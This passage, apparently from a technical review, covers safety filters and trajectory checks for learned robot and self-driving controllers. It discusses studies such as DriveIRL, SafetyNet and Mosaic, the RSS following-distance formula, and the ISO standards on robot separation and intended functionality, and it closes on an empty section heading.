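Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, used simulations to test barrier filters that rely on a model of the dynamics learned from data. The tasks included CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, and flying a quadrotor. Across six such tasks, their main method never broke a limit that the filter protected. The same learning algorithm without a filter broke these limits in up to 58 percent of episodes, depending on the task.

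The filter enforced only the limits that had a barrier function. The three-dimensional quadrotor stayed above its minimum altitude but broke other limits, such as those on speed and tilt, on 6.3 percent of steps when hovering and 12.6 percent when following a path.

Kushwaha and Biron then changed the simulated machines without updating the filters. When they made the three-dimensional quadrotor 5 percent heavier, it fell below its altitude floor in every episode. Its thrust could vary by only 10 percent around the level the standard quadrotor needed to hover, so the extra weight took half of its spare lift. This cut its maximum upward acceleration from about 1 m/s² to less than 0.5 m/s², so it needed slightly more than twice the distance to stop a descent.

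Kushwaha and Biron replaced the learned model with the simulator's own, more accurate equations for the standard weight, but the heavier quadrotor still failed every time. When they instead widened the safety margins, choosing them by testing under a mixture of disturbances that included the extra weight, at most 16 percent of the heavier quadrotor's episodes remained unsafe. This suggests that the quadrotor usually had enough lift to avoid the floor, but the original filter used it too late.

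A delay of one control step made every tested method unsafe on CartPole. The filtered version broke a protected limit in 93 percent of episodes when balancing in place and in every episode when following a target. Three versions without a filter did so in 77 to 100 percent of episodes. None of the tested margins made the filtered system safe enough to pass the safety test.

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) had better results with a simulated small racing car. It drove at 4 m/s along a cluttered track 50 m long and 4 m wide. An episode counted as unsafe if the car hit something or left the track. The researchers also reduced the tire friction but left the coefficient in the filter's models at 1.0.

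| Friction coefficient | Track layouts | Unsafe with the planner alone | Unsafe with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 16 | 7 | 1 |

Sixteen layouts are too few for a precise estimate. Even the difference at 0.70 could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it is in the same direction as the clearer result at normal friction.

The two studies probably differ because the racing car had more spare control capacity. Its filter was designed to keep sideways acceleration below 80 percent of the grip available at normal friction, or about 7.8 m/s². At a friction coefficient of 0.85, the tires could provide about 8.3 m/s². At 0.70 they could provide only 6.9 m/s², so the filter's limit was too high, but the car rarely needed that much. At normal friction, the planner's commands required more than 90 percent of the available grip on only 4 to 5 percent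 of steps. The car could also brake to a stop, while the quadrotor had to keep supporting its own weight.

The racing filter also failed at 6 m/s, when the front tires reached the limit of their grip. It steered the car into the wall, even though the friction matched its models.

### Keeping a machine safe but stuck

A filter that prevents a collision can also prevent the machine from finishing its task. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction has a goal directly behind a wide wall, and its controller proposes to drive straight toward the goal. The filter removes the part of the motion that points into the wall. In this case that is the entire motion, so the robot stops. If something pushes the robot slightly to one side, the controller steers it back toward the same spot. Control engineers call such a stopping point a stable unwanted equilibrium. With a round pillar instead of a wall,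 a slight sideways push would send the robot around it.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that for a common type of filter these equilibria lie on the edge of the safe set, at points where the filter exactly cancels the motion the main controller would produce. The positions of the equilibria don't depend on which valid h describes the safe set or on how fast h may fall, so adjusting γ can't remove a deadlock. The designer has to change something else, such as the proposed command, perhaps by using a planner that finds a way around the wall.

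The racing car also stalled more often with the filter. At normal friction, it stalled on 31 of the 200 layouts, compared with 20 for the planner alone. It finished 169 layouts with the filter and 168 without, so almost all of the unsafe runs that the filter eliminated became stalls.

How a filter intervenes can make a large difference. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tested filters on a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag of candy without spilling it, making 60 attempts with each method.

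| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to a safe fallback | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Picks a nearby safe command | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented the spills but did not increase the number of successful lifts. The other filter kept more of the proposed motion and often guided the arm to a safe grasp.

A filter can also keep one quantity within its limits while another grows without limit. Choi and colleagues show that this can happen to parts of the state that the barrier function does not cover, even if they would have stayed bounded without the filter. A filter that only keeps a cart away from a wall, for example, could make the cart drop the pole it is balancing. Choi and colleagues recommend checking the stability of the rest of the system as well as the barrier condition.

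### When one step ahead is too late

The barrier filters in both 2026 studies choose only the next command, so they may act too late when avoiding a danger takes several different actions in sequence. Kushwaha and Biron tested a robot that pushes itself forward in the direction it faces, so it has to turn before it can push away from a corridor wall. On 10.6 percent of steps, the filter could not satisfy its barrier conditions with one command and relaxed them. The robot with the filter was unsafe in 26 percent of episodes, compared with 16 percent for a robot that had learned from penalties and had no filter.

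Larger margins didn't help, because the filter relaxed the conditions by more. Before training, Kushwaha and Biron had calculated the ratio of how much one command could change h to the margin the filter needed. It was 0.91 for this task and 1.38 for a similar task where the filter worked. The check ranked the two tasks correctly, but both ratios were below the warning level of 2, so it didn't predict which task would fail.

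A predictive filter can plan the turn and the push together. Vamsi and colleagues conclude that their racing car needs a predictive method at 6 m/s. Planning further ahead takes more computing time, and the filter would still need an accurate model of the tires.

### Learning to rely on the filter

A controller that learns while a filter corrects its commands may never learn to act safely on its own. When Kushwaha and Biron switched off the filter after training, controllers for the CartPole balancing task broke a protected limit in 29.5 percent of episodes, almost as often as controllers trained without a filter. The quadrotor controllers relied on the filter much less. Without it, at most 2.1 percent of their episodes were unsafe on average in any task.

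The filter can also hide information that a controller needs for learning. For example, at 15 m/s and a gap of 20 m, the braking car's filter with γ = 1 replaces every proposed acceleration above −5.5 m/s² with braking at 5.5 m/s². Proposals to hold speed and to accelerate hard then have the same result, so the learning algorithm gets no signal about which is better. This effect stopped learning altogether in 4 of 10 CartPole runs. In one of them, the filter turned 55 percent of the possible commands into a single command.

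Kushwaha and Biron solved this by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of the filter's correction. A proposal far outside the permitted range then scored worse than one just outside it, and all four runs recovered.

Learning from passengers' comparisons could have the same problem. If the filter turns two different proposals into the same drive, a passenger has no basis for preferring one, and their answer can't be used to tell which objective is better. Recording the proposed commands as well as the filtered ones would at least show where this happened.

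### What learned safe sets give up

When engineers have no formula for the safe set and too many state variables to compute it on a grid, they can train a neural network to estimate it. Vamsi and colleagues trained theirs on simulated states, labeling a state safe if at least one of 22 emergency maneuvers would avoid a collision. By these labels, the share of states in which a crash was already unavoidable rose from 0.34 percent below 1 m/s to 4.37 percent above 4 m/s, excluding states where the car was already touching something.

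The network classified 1.7 percent of unsafe test states near obstacles as safe. When the researchers raised the score threshold for classifying a state as safe from 0 to 0.2, the network made no such errors on the test data. This is good evidence for states like those in the test, but it doesn't prove that the network is right about every state the car could reach. The filter can relax the learned safety condition but not the hard limits on steering and acceleration commands, so the proof that commands stay within those limits doesn't depend on the network.

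Nakamura and colleagues' filter learns from camera images. A formula for when candy will spill from a bag would be very hard to write, but a person can easily label images in which it has spilled. The filter learns a compressed description of the images, a model of how that description changes, and an estimate of which situations will lead to a spill. They state that relying on these learned parts rules out formal safety guarantees. No candy spilled in 60 attempts with the filter, but the attempts started from only three arrangements of the arm and the bag.

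Learned dynamics models can also become less reliable as the controller improves. Kushwaha and Biron set a margin that covered 95 percent of the model's errors on the data used to choose it. The trained controllers issued different commands, and for one quadrotor controller the margin covered only 3 percent of errors. Collecting data with more varied commands raised typical coverage on the quadrotor tasks to 88–96 percent.

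They also tested finished controllers directly, without assuming that the model was accurate. If at most 8 of 300 new episodes are unsafe, the test certifies with 95 percent confidence that the risk per episode is no more than 5 percent. Of 80 controllers trained with a filter, 68 passed. A 5 percent risk per episode would be far too high for a car, and certifying a much smaller one would take many more episodes. The certificate applies only to the controller as tested, under the test conditions, so further training or a heavier load would require a new one.

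## Planners that discard unsafe trajectories and rank the rest

Instead of relying on a filter to correct a single command, some planners choose among many complete trajectories. At each planning step, the software does four things:

1. It generates a set of candidate trajectories from the current state.
2. It tests each candidate against explicit limits and removes those that fail.
3. It scores the remaining candidates with a learned function and selects the best.
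4. It executes the first part of that trajectory, then starts again.

If C is the set of candidates and S is the set of trajectories that pass the tests, the planner selects the trajectory in C ∩ S with the lowest learned cost σ. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes such a design for robots and notes that a rejected candidate never runs, however well it scores.

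An MPC optimizer usually needs an objective and constraints whose gradients it can calculate, whereas a planner of this kind only has to test and score a finite list of trajectories. The learned scoring function can therefore be almost any neural network, and the safety tests can be ordinary code that returns yes or no.

### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

The self-driving company Motional ran an early road test of a planner called DriveIRL. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe the planner in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and call it the first based on inverse reinforcement learning to drive a car in dense city traffic.

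Its hand-written generator combines the route with a range of constant accelerations, from braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and adds smooth curves that bring the car back to the center of its lane. This usually produces 50 to 150 candidate trajectories.

The safety check simulates the car driving a candidate trajectory for 1 second and then braking at 2.5 m/s², with jerk limited to 3.5 m/s³. It assumes all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s². The candidate passes if the gap to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 m. Every accepted candidate comes with a known way to stop after its first second, similar to the backup plan in a predictive safety filter.

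The ranker is a small neural network with about 88,700 parameters. Its inputs include the time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, the speed limit, and the candidate's highest jerk and sideways acceleration. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained it by the maximum-entropy method on about 334 hours of skilled human driving in Las Vegas. As in Morales and Ferreri's study of motorized chairs, the candidate closest to the driver's path counted as the driver's choice, but here the training software removed unsafe candidates first. Without that step, the simulated collision rate rose from 0.001 to 0.036, so the safety check also improved what the ranker learned.

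They then tested the planner on 3,000 simulated scenes of 10 seconds each and compared it with a standard hand-written formula for following another car.

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Progress score | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL without the check | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.986 | 0.830 |
| DriveIRL with the check | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.971 | 0.815 |
| Car-following formula | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.987 | 0.898 |

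The collision rates correspond to about nine scenes without the check and three with it, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The drop in tailgating, from about 51 scenes to 18, is clearer. Tailgating here means a gap under 1.5 m, the distance the check enforces. The progress score depends on whether the car moved at least a meter along its route and stayed close to it. The score is lower with the check, probably because the car stood still in more scenes.

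The collision rate counts only collisions in which DriveIRL hit a vehicle in front of it. The other vehicles replayed recorded drives and could not react, so a car behind would run into DriveIRL whenever DriveIRL slowed down more than the original driver had. Leaving out these false collisions is reasonable, but it means the test could not show whether the check's extra caution would cause real rear-end collisions.

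On the Las Vegas Strip, a safety driver was required to take over in places such as construction zones and bus stops. Without the check, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the driver intervened twice because of undesired behavior. With the check, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where required. These drives show that the planner could handle real traffic, but they are far too short to show that the check made the car safer.

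### When the car ahead brakes harder than expected

DriveIRL's check does not cover a lead car that brakes harder than 3.5 m/s². On a dry road, most cars can brake about twice as hard.

Suppose the DriveIRL car and the car ahead are both travelling at 15 m/s, the speed limit on the Strip, and a candidate trajectory keeps the DriveIRL car at that speed. If the DriveIRL car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes as the check prescribes, it stops in 65.3 m. The lead car, braking at 3.5 m/s², stops in 32.1 m. The candidate therefore passes if the gap is at least 34.7 m.

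If the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it stops in 18.75 m. With the minimum gap, a car that followed the checked plan would hit it at about 7.7 m/s. The DriveIRL car could still avoid the collision because its generator also offers braking at 5 m/s². If it braked that hard after the first second, it would stop about 16 m short. However, the check doesn't establish that the car will always have enough spare braking.

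Designing for the harder braking would raise the required gap from 34.7 m to about 48 m, or 3.2 seconds of travel. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long.

The check also covers only the vehicle ahead, so a car in the next lane doesn't affect it until that car moves over. In one clip from the Las Vegas tests, the planner handled a sharp cut-in badly and the safety driver had to take over. In another, it successfully handled a sharp cut-in at 10.5 m/s.

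Sudden braking by a lead car is also hard for more recent learned planners. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two of them on 82 simulated scenes in which the lead vehicle brakes. Flow Planner failed in 57 percent of these scenes, up from 14 percent in the original versions of the scenes, and Diffusion Planner failed in 28 percent, up from 9 percent. In almost all the failures, the planner was at fault for hitting the braking vehicle.

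### Repairing a single learned plan

A planner can also check a trajectory after the learned part has chosen it. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system from Woven Planet, a Toyota company, in which a neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving proposes one trajectory. Hand-written software tests whether the vehicle can physically follow it, whether it obeys traffic rules such as stopping at red lights, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users.

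If the trajectory fails, the software generates alternatives that follow the lane. Some keep a steady speed, some keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some make an emergency stop. The software applies the same tests to these and, of those that pass, executes the one closest to the network's proposal.

Vitelli and colleagues measured the effect in simulation, using 80 hours of recorded driving that the network had not seen.

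| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | Network with checks and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Passive driving means the car fell behind the human driver's position while moving at least 5 m/s slower. Collisions fell by 95 percent and stayed low even with networks trained on less than 50 hours of data. There was still about one collision every 217 miles, although this count includes any pass within 5 cm of an obstacle or the edge of the road.

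The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers. The car followed a replacement trajectory for about 7.9 percent of the driving time because the network's own plan had failed a test.

Vitelli and colleagues also report a failure in simulation. Each of the network's plans had passed the tests, but together they brought the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic and left it with poor options when an oncoming vehicle abruptly changed speed. The replacement trajectory could not restore a comfortable distance.

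The safe trajectory closest to the network's proposal may not be the one passengers would prefer. Suppose the network proposes the "too late" plan for the braking car, which holds speed for 3 seconds and hits the stopped vehicle. The late plan, which holds speed for 2.5 seconds, is the closest safe alternative, so a SafetyNet-style repair would choose it. If a passenger preferred the gentle stop, a planner that ranks all the safe candidates could choose it instead.

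How much a repair helps also depends on the planner and the test. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) refined the plans of an existing driving network on 220 simulated routes. Collisions fell only from 117 to 97, but the car also drove farther, so collisions per kilometer fell from 8.19 to 5.62. On a subset of 36 routes, removing the test for whether a refined plan was feasible raised collisions from 10 to 17, while the distance driven changed by less than 0.2 percent.

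### How much the checks and the choice contribute

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately. Its system takes one trajectory from a learned planner and one from a rule-based planner. It rejects any trajectory that it predicts will lead to an at-fault collision within 2 seconds, then uses a hand-written scoring function to choose between those that remain. The collision checks would work the same way with a learned scoring function.

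Over 1,118 simulated scenarios, the system had 16 at-fault collisions with the checks and 40 without them. With the same checks but only one planner, it had 15 or 17, depending on the planner, so having a choice of planners did not prevent more collisions. The choice did improve the driving in other ways, raising the overall benchmark score from 93.37 for the better single planner to 94.18.

Both trajectories failed the check in 197 of 166,806 time steps, or 0.12 percent. The car then braked in a straight line at 8 m/s². This emergency stop does not have to pass the check, because the system has no other fallback.

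Le Large and colleagues judged that no planner could have avoided ten of the 16 remaining collisions and that the benchmark had wrongly classified two others as the car's fault. The last four came from noisy perception and from the assumption that other vehicles keep their current velocity. Under that assumption, the planner predicts that a car about to turn across the road will continue straight, so it can accept a trajectory that leads to a collision.

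A fallback matters more when candidates fail often. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a similar filter on simulated robot arms. The filter runs candidates in the simulator and tries a fallback only if it predicts that every candidate is unsafe. Without the fallbacks, it did 5.8 percentage points worse on one set of tasks and 9.5 points worse on another. On the second set, the full filter lowered one controller's success rate from 88 to 83 percent but raised the share of attempts that were both successful and safe by 19.5 points. The method needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state before each trial. A physical robot's surroundings can't be reset like that, so the filter's predictions would be less accurate there.

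### What the ranker has to choose from

The ranker can only choose from the trajectories that the generator produces. All of DriveIRL's candidates return to the planned route, and none brakes harder than 5 m/s². If a crate fell 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, a planner with these candidates could not avoid it, because stopping would take 22.5 m. Swerving into an empty lane might avoid the crate, but none of the candidates would do that. An optimizer that can steer freely could search for such a path.

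For ordinary driving, generators already cover the possible trajectories well. Phan-Minh and colleagues found that DriveIRL's closest candidate to the human driver's path was about 0.31 m away on average over 6 seconds, counting a penalty for differences in heading. The candidate the ranker selected was about 1.22 m away. The generator therefore produced more human-like trajectories than the ranker selected, though the human path was not necessarily the best one.

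*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) found a similar gap on a driving benchmark scored out of 100. Always picking the best available candidate would have averaged 99.61, while the learned scorer's choices averaged 94.93.

One reason may be a lack of training examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* that many strong planners propose mostly safe trajectories, so scorers trained on those trajectories get few such examples. The researchers created some by shifting recorded human trajectories sideways toward the edge of the road and forward toward the vehicle ahead.

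Adding candidate trajectories does not always help, because each one gives the ranker another chance to make a mistake. *CLOVER* (2026) warns that directly maximizing an imperfect learned score can exploit its errors, as happened when objectives fitted to simulated masses predicted choices well but produced poor control. The explicit checks restrict the ranker to trajectories that pass, but it can still choose one that is slow, uncomfortable or dangerous in a way that the checks don't measure.

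### Driving models tuned on human ratings

Some recent research trains the driving model itself on people's judgments so that it generates better trajectories. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo research dataset of 4,021 unusual driving scenes. For some of these scenes, trained raters scored three possible 5-second trajectories from 0 to 10. Each trajectory starts with 10 points, and raters normally deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when several problems occur together.

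A model's trajectory will rarely match a rated one exactly, so the benchmark allows a tolerance. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, a trajectory receives the full rating if it is within 4 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways of the rated one after 3 seconds, and within 7.2 m and 1.8 m after 5 seconds. Outside these distances the score drops quickly, but never below 4. In one example, every rated trajectory turns left and the model turns right, so it scores 4.

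The tolerance is large enough that a plan that crashes can score as well as one that stops in time. Suppose raters give the braking car's late stop a 10. The "too late" plan is 0.75 m farther along after 3 seconds and 6.75 m after 5 seconds. Both distances are within the tolerance, so this plan also scores 10, even though it hits the stopped vehicle. An explicit collision check would reject it.

Researchers have used the score for training as well as testing. Poutine, a model trained by reinforcement learning with the score as its reward, scored 7.986, the highest of the six methods that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail. AutoVLA, a similar model rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, scored 7.556. The two models also used different training data, so the reward may not explain the difference. In this benchmark the models only propose trajectories for recorded scenes and do not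 control a car, so the ratings have no effect on driving that a safety check could correct. The results also give no evidence about Waymo's robotaxis.

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has used human feedback to change a planner's driving style. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) collected 4,489 clips of driving that annotators labeled aggressive, and rewarded the planner for producing trajectories close to the recorded ones. Five professional annotators then compared the tuned planner with the original in 199 scenes, chosen because the original's style was far from the target. They judged the tuned planner at least as good a match for the aggressive style in 75 percent of comparisons.

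The annotators were judging style, so these results don't show whether the driving was safe. In one scene, the original planner followed people on the road, while the tuned planner crossed into the oncoming lane to pass them. The system generates candidate trajectories and rejects unsuitable ones, but the paper does not specify the rules for rejecting them, so a reader can't tell which aggressive maneuvers the system would block.

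*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner on production vehicles in China that learns from drivers who take over. A network generates 32 trajectories ten times a second, and a learned selector picks one. Training the planner to copy what drivers did after taking over can make it worse, because drivers often react late or intervene when the car's plan was fine.

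The researchers therefore created extra candidates by moving each driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the network's own plans. They trained a scorer to score what the car had done in the 6 seconds before a takeover lower than the alternatives. The planner then learned from a candidate wherever one scored clearly higher.

This raised the success rate in 587 difficult simulated scenes from 70.9 to 81.6 percent, using data from 11,162 takeovers. Copying the drivers directly gave 75.3 percent. The updated planner still failed in almost one scene in five, sometimes by colliding or hitting a curb. Ren and colleagues describe automatic checks for these failures in the simulator, but the only check they describe on the road is the human driver.

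### What companies disclose about their checks

Motional and Woven Planet published explanations of how their checks worked, along with test results. Companies with newer commercial systems have mostly published general descriptions, which are reasonable evidence of the intended design but not of how well it works.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, calls its design a proposer-ranker. Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment* that the proposer generates only trajectories that a truck can physically drive. The ranker uses a reward learned from expert driving and from people's preferences between options in virtual tests. Urmson (2024) writes in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* that engineers build strict traffic laws, such as stopping at red lights, into the system as "invariants" instead of relying on it to learn them.

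Bagnell places the more complex requirements inside the ranking stage, such as the requirement that the truck not avoid one collision by causing another. It is unclear from the posts whether breaking such a requirement removes a proposal or only adds a large penalty. With a penalty, a proposal that breaks the requirement could still rank first if its learned reward were high enough. Neither post includes test results, and both date from mid-2024, so Aurora's current trucks may work differently.

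Waymo's separate validation layer depends partly on the learned model. According to Waymo, the model that generates the trajectories also supplies signals for validating them, along with a structured description of objects and roads. The description makes explicit checks possible, because software can test for a collision only if it knows where the objects are. But if the model misses a pedestrian, both the trajectory and the check could be wrong for the same reason. Waymo may have other sources of information that guard against this, but the post doesn't describe any. It also omits how often the layer rejects a trajectory and what thresholds it uses.

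NVIDIA describes a different arrangement for its driver-assistance software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which was due on US roads by the end of 2026. A learned system does the main driving while a "classical safety stack" runs in parallel. The software is level 2, so a human driver must supervise it. In its announcement, NVIDIA says the second stack provides redundancy and guardrails, but doesn't explain what happens when the two disagree. The classical stack could veto a trajectory, replace it with its own, or act only in an emergency, and these options would offer quite different protection.

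## Where the limits come from

Someone has to choose the numbers that a planner uses to accept or reject a trajectory. DriveIRL's check would require a longer gap if it assumed that the vehicle ahead could brake harder, and the software would enforce either gap just as strictly. Engineers usually choose these numbers, sometimes using published standards. Researchers have also developed ways to learn limits from the people who watch or operate a machine.

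### A rule for following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS is meant to turn drivers' legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others into conditions that software can check. No car can rule out every crash, because a car surrounded by others on a highway can't escape if they close in. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can cope with other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

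One RSS rule sets the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead that is moving in the same direction:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2a_rear) − v_f² / (2a_front)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car speeds up at a_accel during the response time and then brakes at a_rear, while the front car brakes at a_front from the start. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

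Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s. It covers 7.75 m and reaches 16 m/s before it starts to brake. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 32 m. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 14.1 m, so the rear car needs a gap of 25.7 m. Changing a single assumption gives a quite different distance.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
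|---|---|
| As above | 25.7 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² | 21.0 m |
| Response takes 1 s | 38.1 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 39.8 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front if the assumptions hold and the front car does not reverse. Whenever the gap falls below d_min, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at a_rear or harder until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The formula accounts for the worst case in that time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

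The proof works for a wide range of values, so it doesn't help an engineer choose between 25.7 m and 15.0 m. If the engineer assumes the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² but a wet road limits it to 4 m/s², a rear car following at 15.0 m can hit the one ahead at about 9.2 m/s.

The meaning of a_rear also varies. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define it as the least braking the rear car will apply, and suggest a higher value for robotic cars because they can brake more effectively than typical human drivers. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the theory, describes it as the hardest comfortable braking. On that reading, the safety rule includes a judgment about passengers' comfort.

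Using the car's full braking ability in the formula would remove that judgment, but it would also shorten the gap. The longer gap, based on comfortable braking, leaves some braking in reserve for events that the formula ignores. Suppose the car ahead hits a stationary truck and stops almost instantly, a case that comfortable braking was never meant to cover. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² would still stop in time from 25.7 m behind, even after accelerating during its response, but from 15.0 m it would hit the wreck at about 11.8 m/s.

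Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value for a_front covers more of what the car ahead might do but also makes the rear car drive more defensively. In the extreme case, the rear car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They argue that regulation should set these values, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly calls the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social" because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

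Hasuo explains that under RSS, if a car follows the rules and still crashes, whoever broke them is responsible. This could help manufacturers by making their legal exposure clearer. It also means that a lower a_front both shortens the required gap and shifts responsibility for some crashes from the rear car to the front one.

### Agreeing on what other road users might do

The engineering association IEEE issued the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022 to make such assumptions more consistent. According to IEEE's working group, the standard lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must consider about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behavior in each of a set of driving scenarios. For a car following another, one such assumption would be how hard the vehicle ahead might brake.

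Developers still have to find the numbers, and in 2024 IEEE published a companion guide, IEEE 3321, with methods for identifying and checking suitable values or ranges. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the approach in IEEE 2846 to driving data to get numerical bounds on how other road users move. Measured bounds are better supported than an engineer's guess, but someone still has to decide how much of the data the bounds should cover. A braking limit that covers 99 percent of recorded braking events leaves out the hardest 1 percent, which may include the emergencies that matter most.

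The choice of scenarios also matters. IEEE (2024) reported that an amendment would add more scenarios and types of road user, and IEEE has since approved it as IEEE 2846a-2025. IEEE says that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard still doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, so a car could make every assumption on the list and still hit a cyclist that its cameras missed.

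### How far a robot must stay from a person

Factory robots that work near people without a fence must similarly be able to stop before they reach a person, even if the person keeps walking toward them. The formula for the distance this requires comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, moved the formulas for this distance into an annex that forms part of the standard's requirements.

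Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the required distance as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person could move while the robot reacts and stops. S_r and S_s are how far the robot moves while reacting and while stopping. C is how far part of the body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. A designer can use the person's measured speed or a fixed value of 1.6 m/s.

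Suppose a robot moves toward a person at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.4 s. At the fixed value of 1.6 m/s, the person could cover 0.8 m in that half second. The robot would cover 0.1 m while reacting and 0.2 m while braking. If the last three terms add up to 0.2 m, the required distance is 1.3 m, most of which comes from the person's assumed speed. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.5 m in the same time, so the robot could not be sure of stopping before contact.

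*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) rearranges the rule to give a maximum speed for each distance. At 0.8 m from the person, the robot in the example may approach at about 0.5 m/s, or at 1.5 m/s if the designer assumes the person is standing still.

A faster robot finishes more work, so researchers have looked for ways to relax worst-case assumptions. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that ordinary sensors can't distinguish a worker from an automated cart, so the robot slows down for both. They proposed a shorter distance for carts and tested thermal cameras that could detect a person up to 4 m away. The shorter distance is safe only if the system never mistakes a person for a cart, and their images show that clothing weakens the heat signal.

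In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) criticize the assumption that a person moves at a constant speed, because it can make the robot stop unnecessarily. Their safety filter also uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance between the person and the robot during a worst-case stop. They tested two versions on a real robot arm, and the one that mainly adjusts the robot's speed deviated from the planned path 63 percent less on average than the other.

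*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a system that tracks workers around a robot, maps the places they occupy most, and uses the map to propose new safety zones. It then compares the new layout with the old one on cost, working time and use of space. The map helps find zones that slow the robot whenever someone walks past. It provides much less evidence about a worker who trips, or runs to catch a falling part, because these events may never occur while the system is recording.

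Besides separation distance, ISO/TS 15066 describes power and force limiting, which allows a moving robot to touch a person if the energy transferred stays below a threshold for that part of the body. A gentle bump on the arm would break the separation rule but satisfy this one. Before choosing any numbers, the designer has to decide whether to prevent contact or only injury.

### When the specification itself is the hazard

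A car that follows at 15.0 m on a wet road can crash even when its sensors, computer and brakes all work as designed, because the designer assumed too much grip. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, doesn't cover this kind of failure. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that no standard existed for whether a self-driving car's decisions are safe when its hardware and software work correctly.

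ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines its goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These include inadequate performance and inadequate specification, either of the whole vehicle or of one of its components. The standard therefore treats a missing or badly chosen limit as a cause of danger in its own right. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate abuse.

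Developers following ISO 21448 look for conditions that could expose such weaknesses, set an acceptable level of risk, and test the vehicle against it. They have to consider both known and unknown scenarios, and keep working on the problem after the vehicle is in service. This approach is sensible because nobody can check the assumptions completely in advance. But the standard provides a framework and guidance rather than a table of safe values, so developers still have to justify the 4 or 6 m/s² in the formula.

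### A safety filter tuned by preferences

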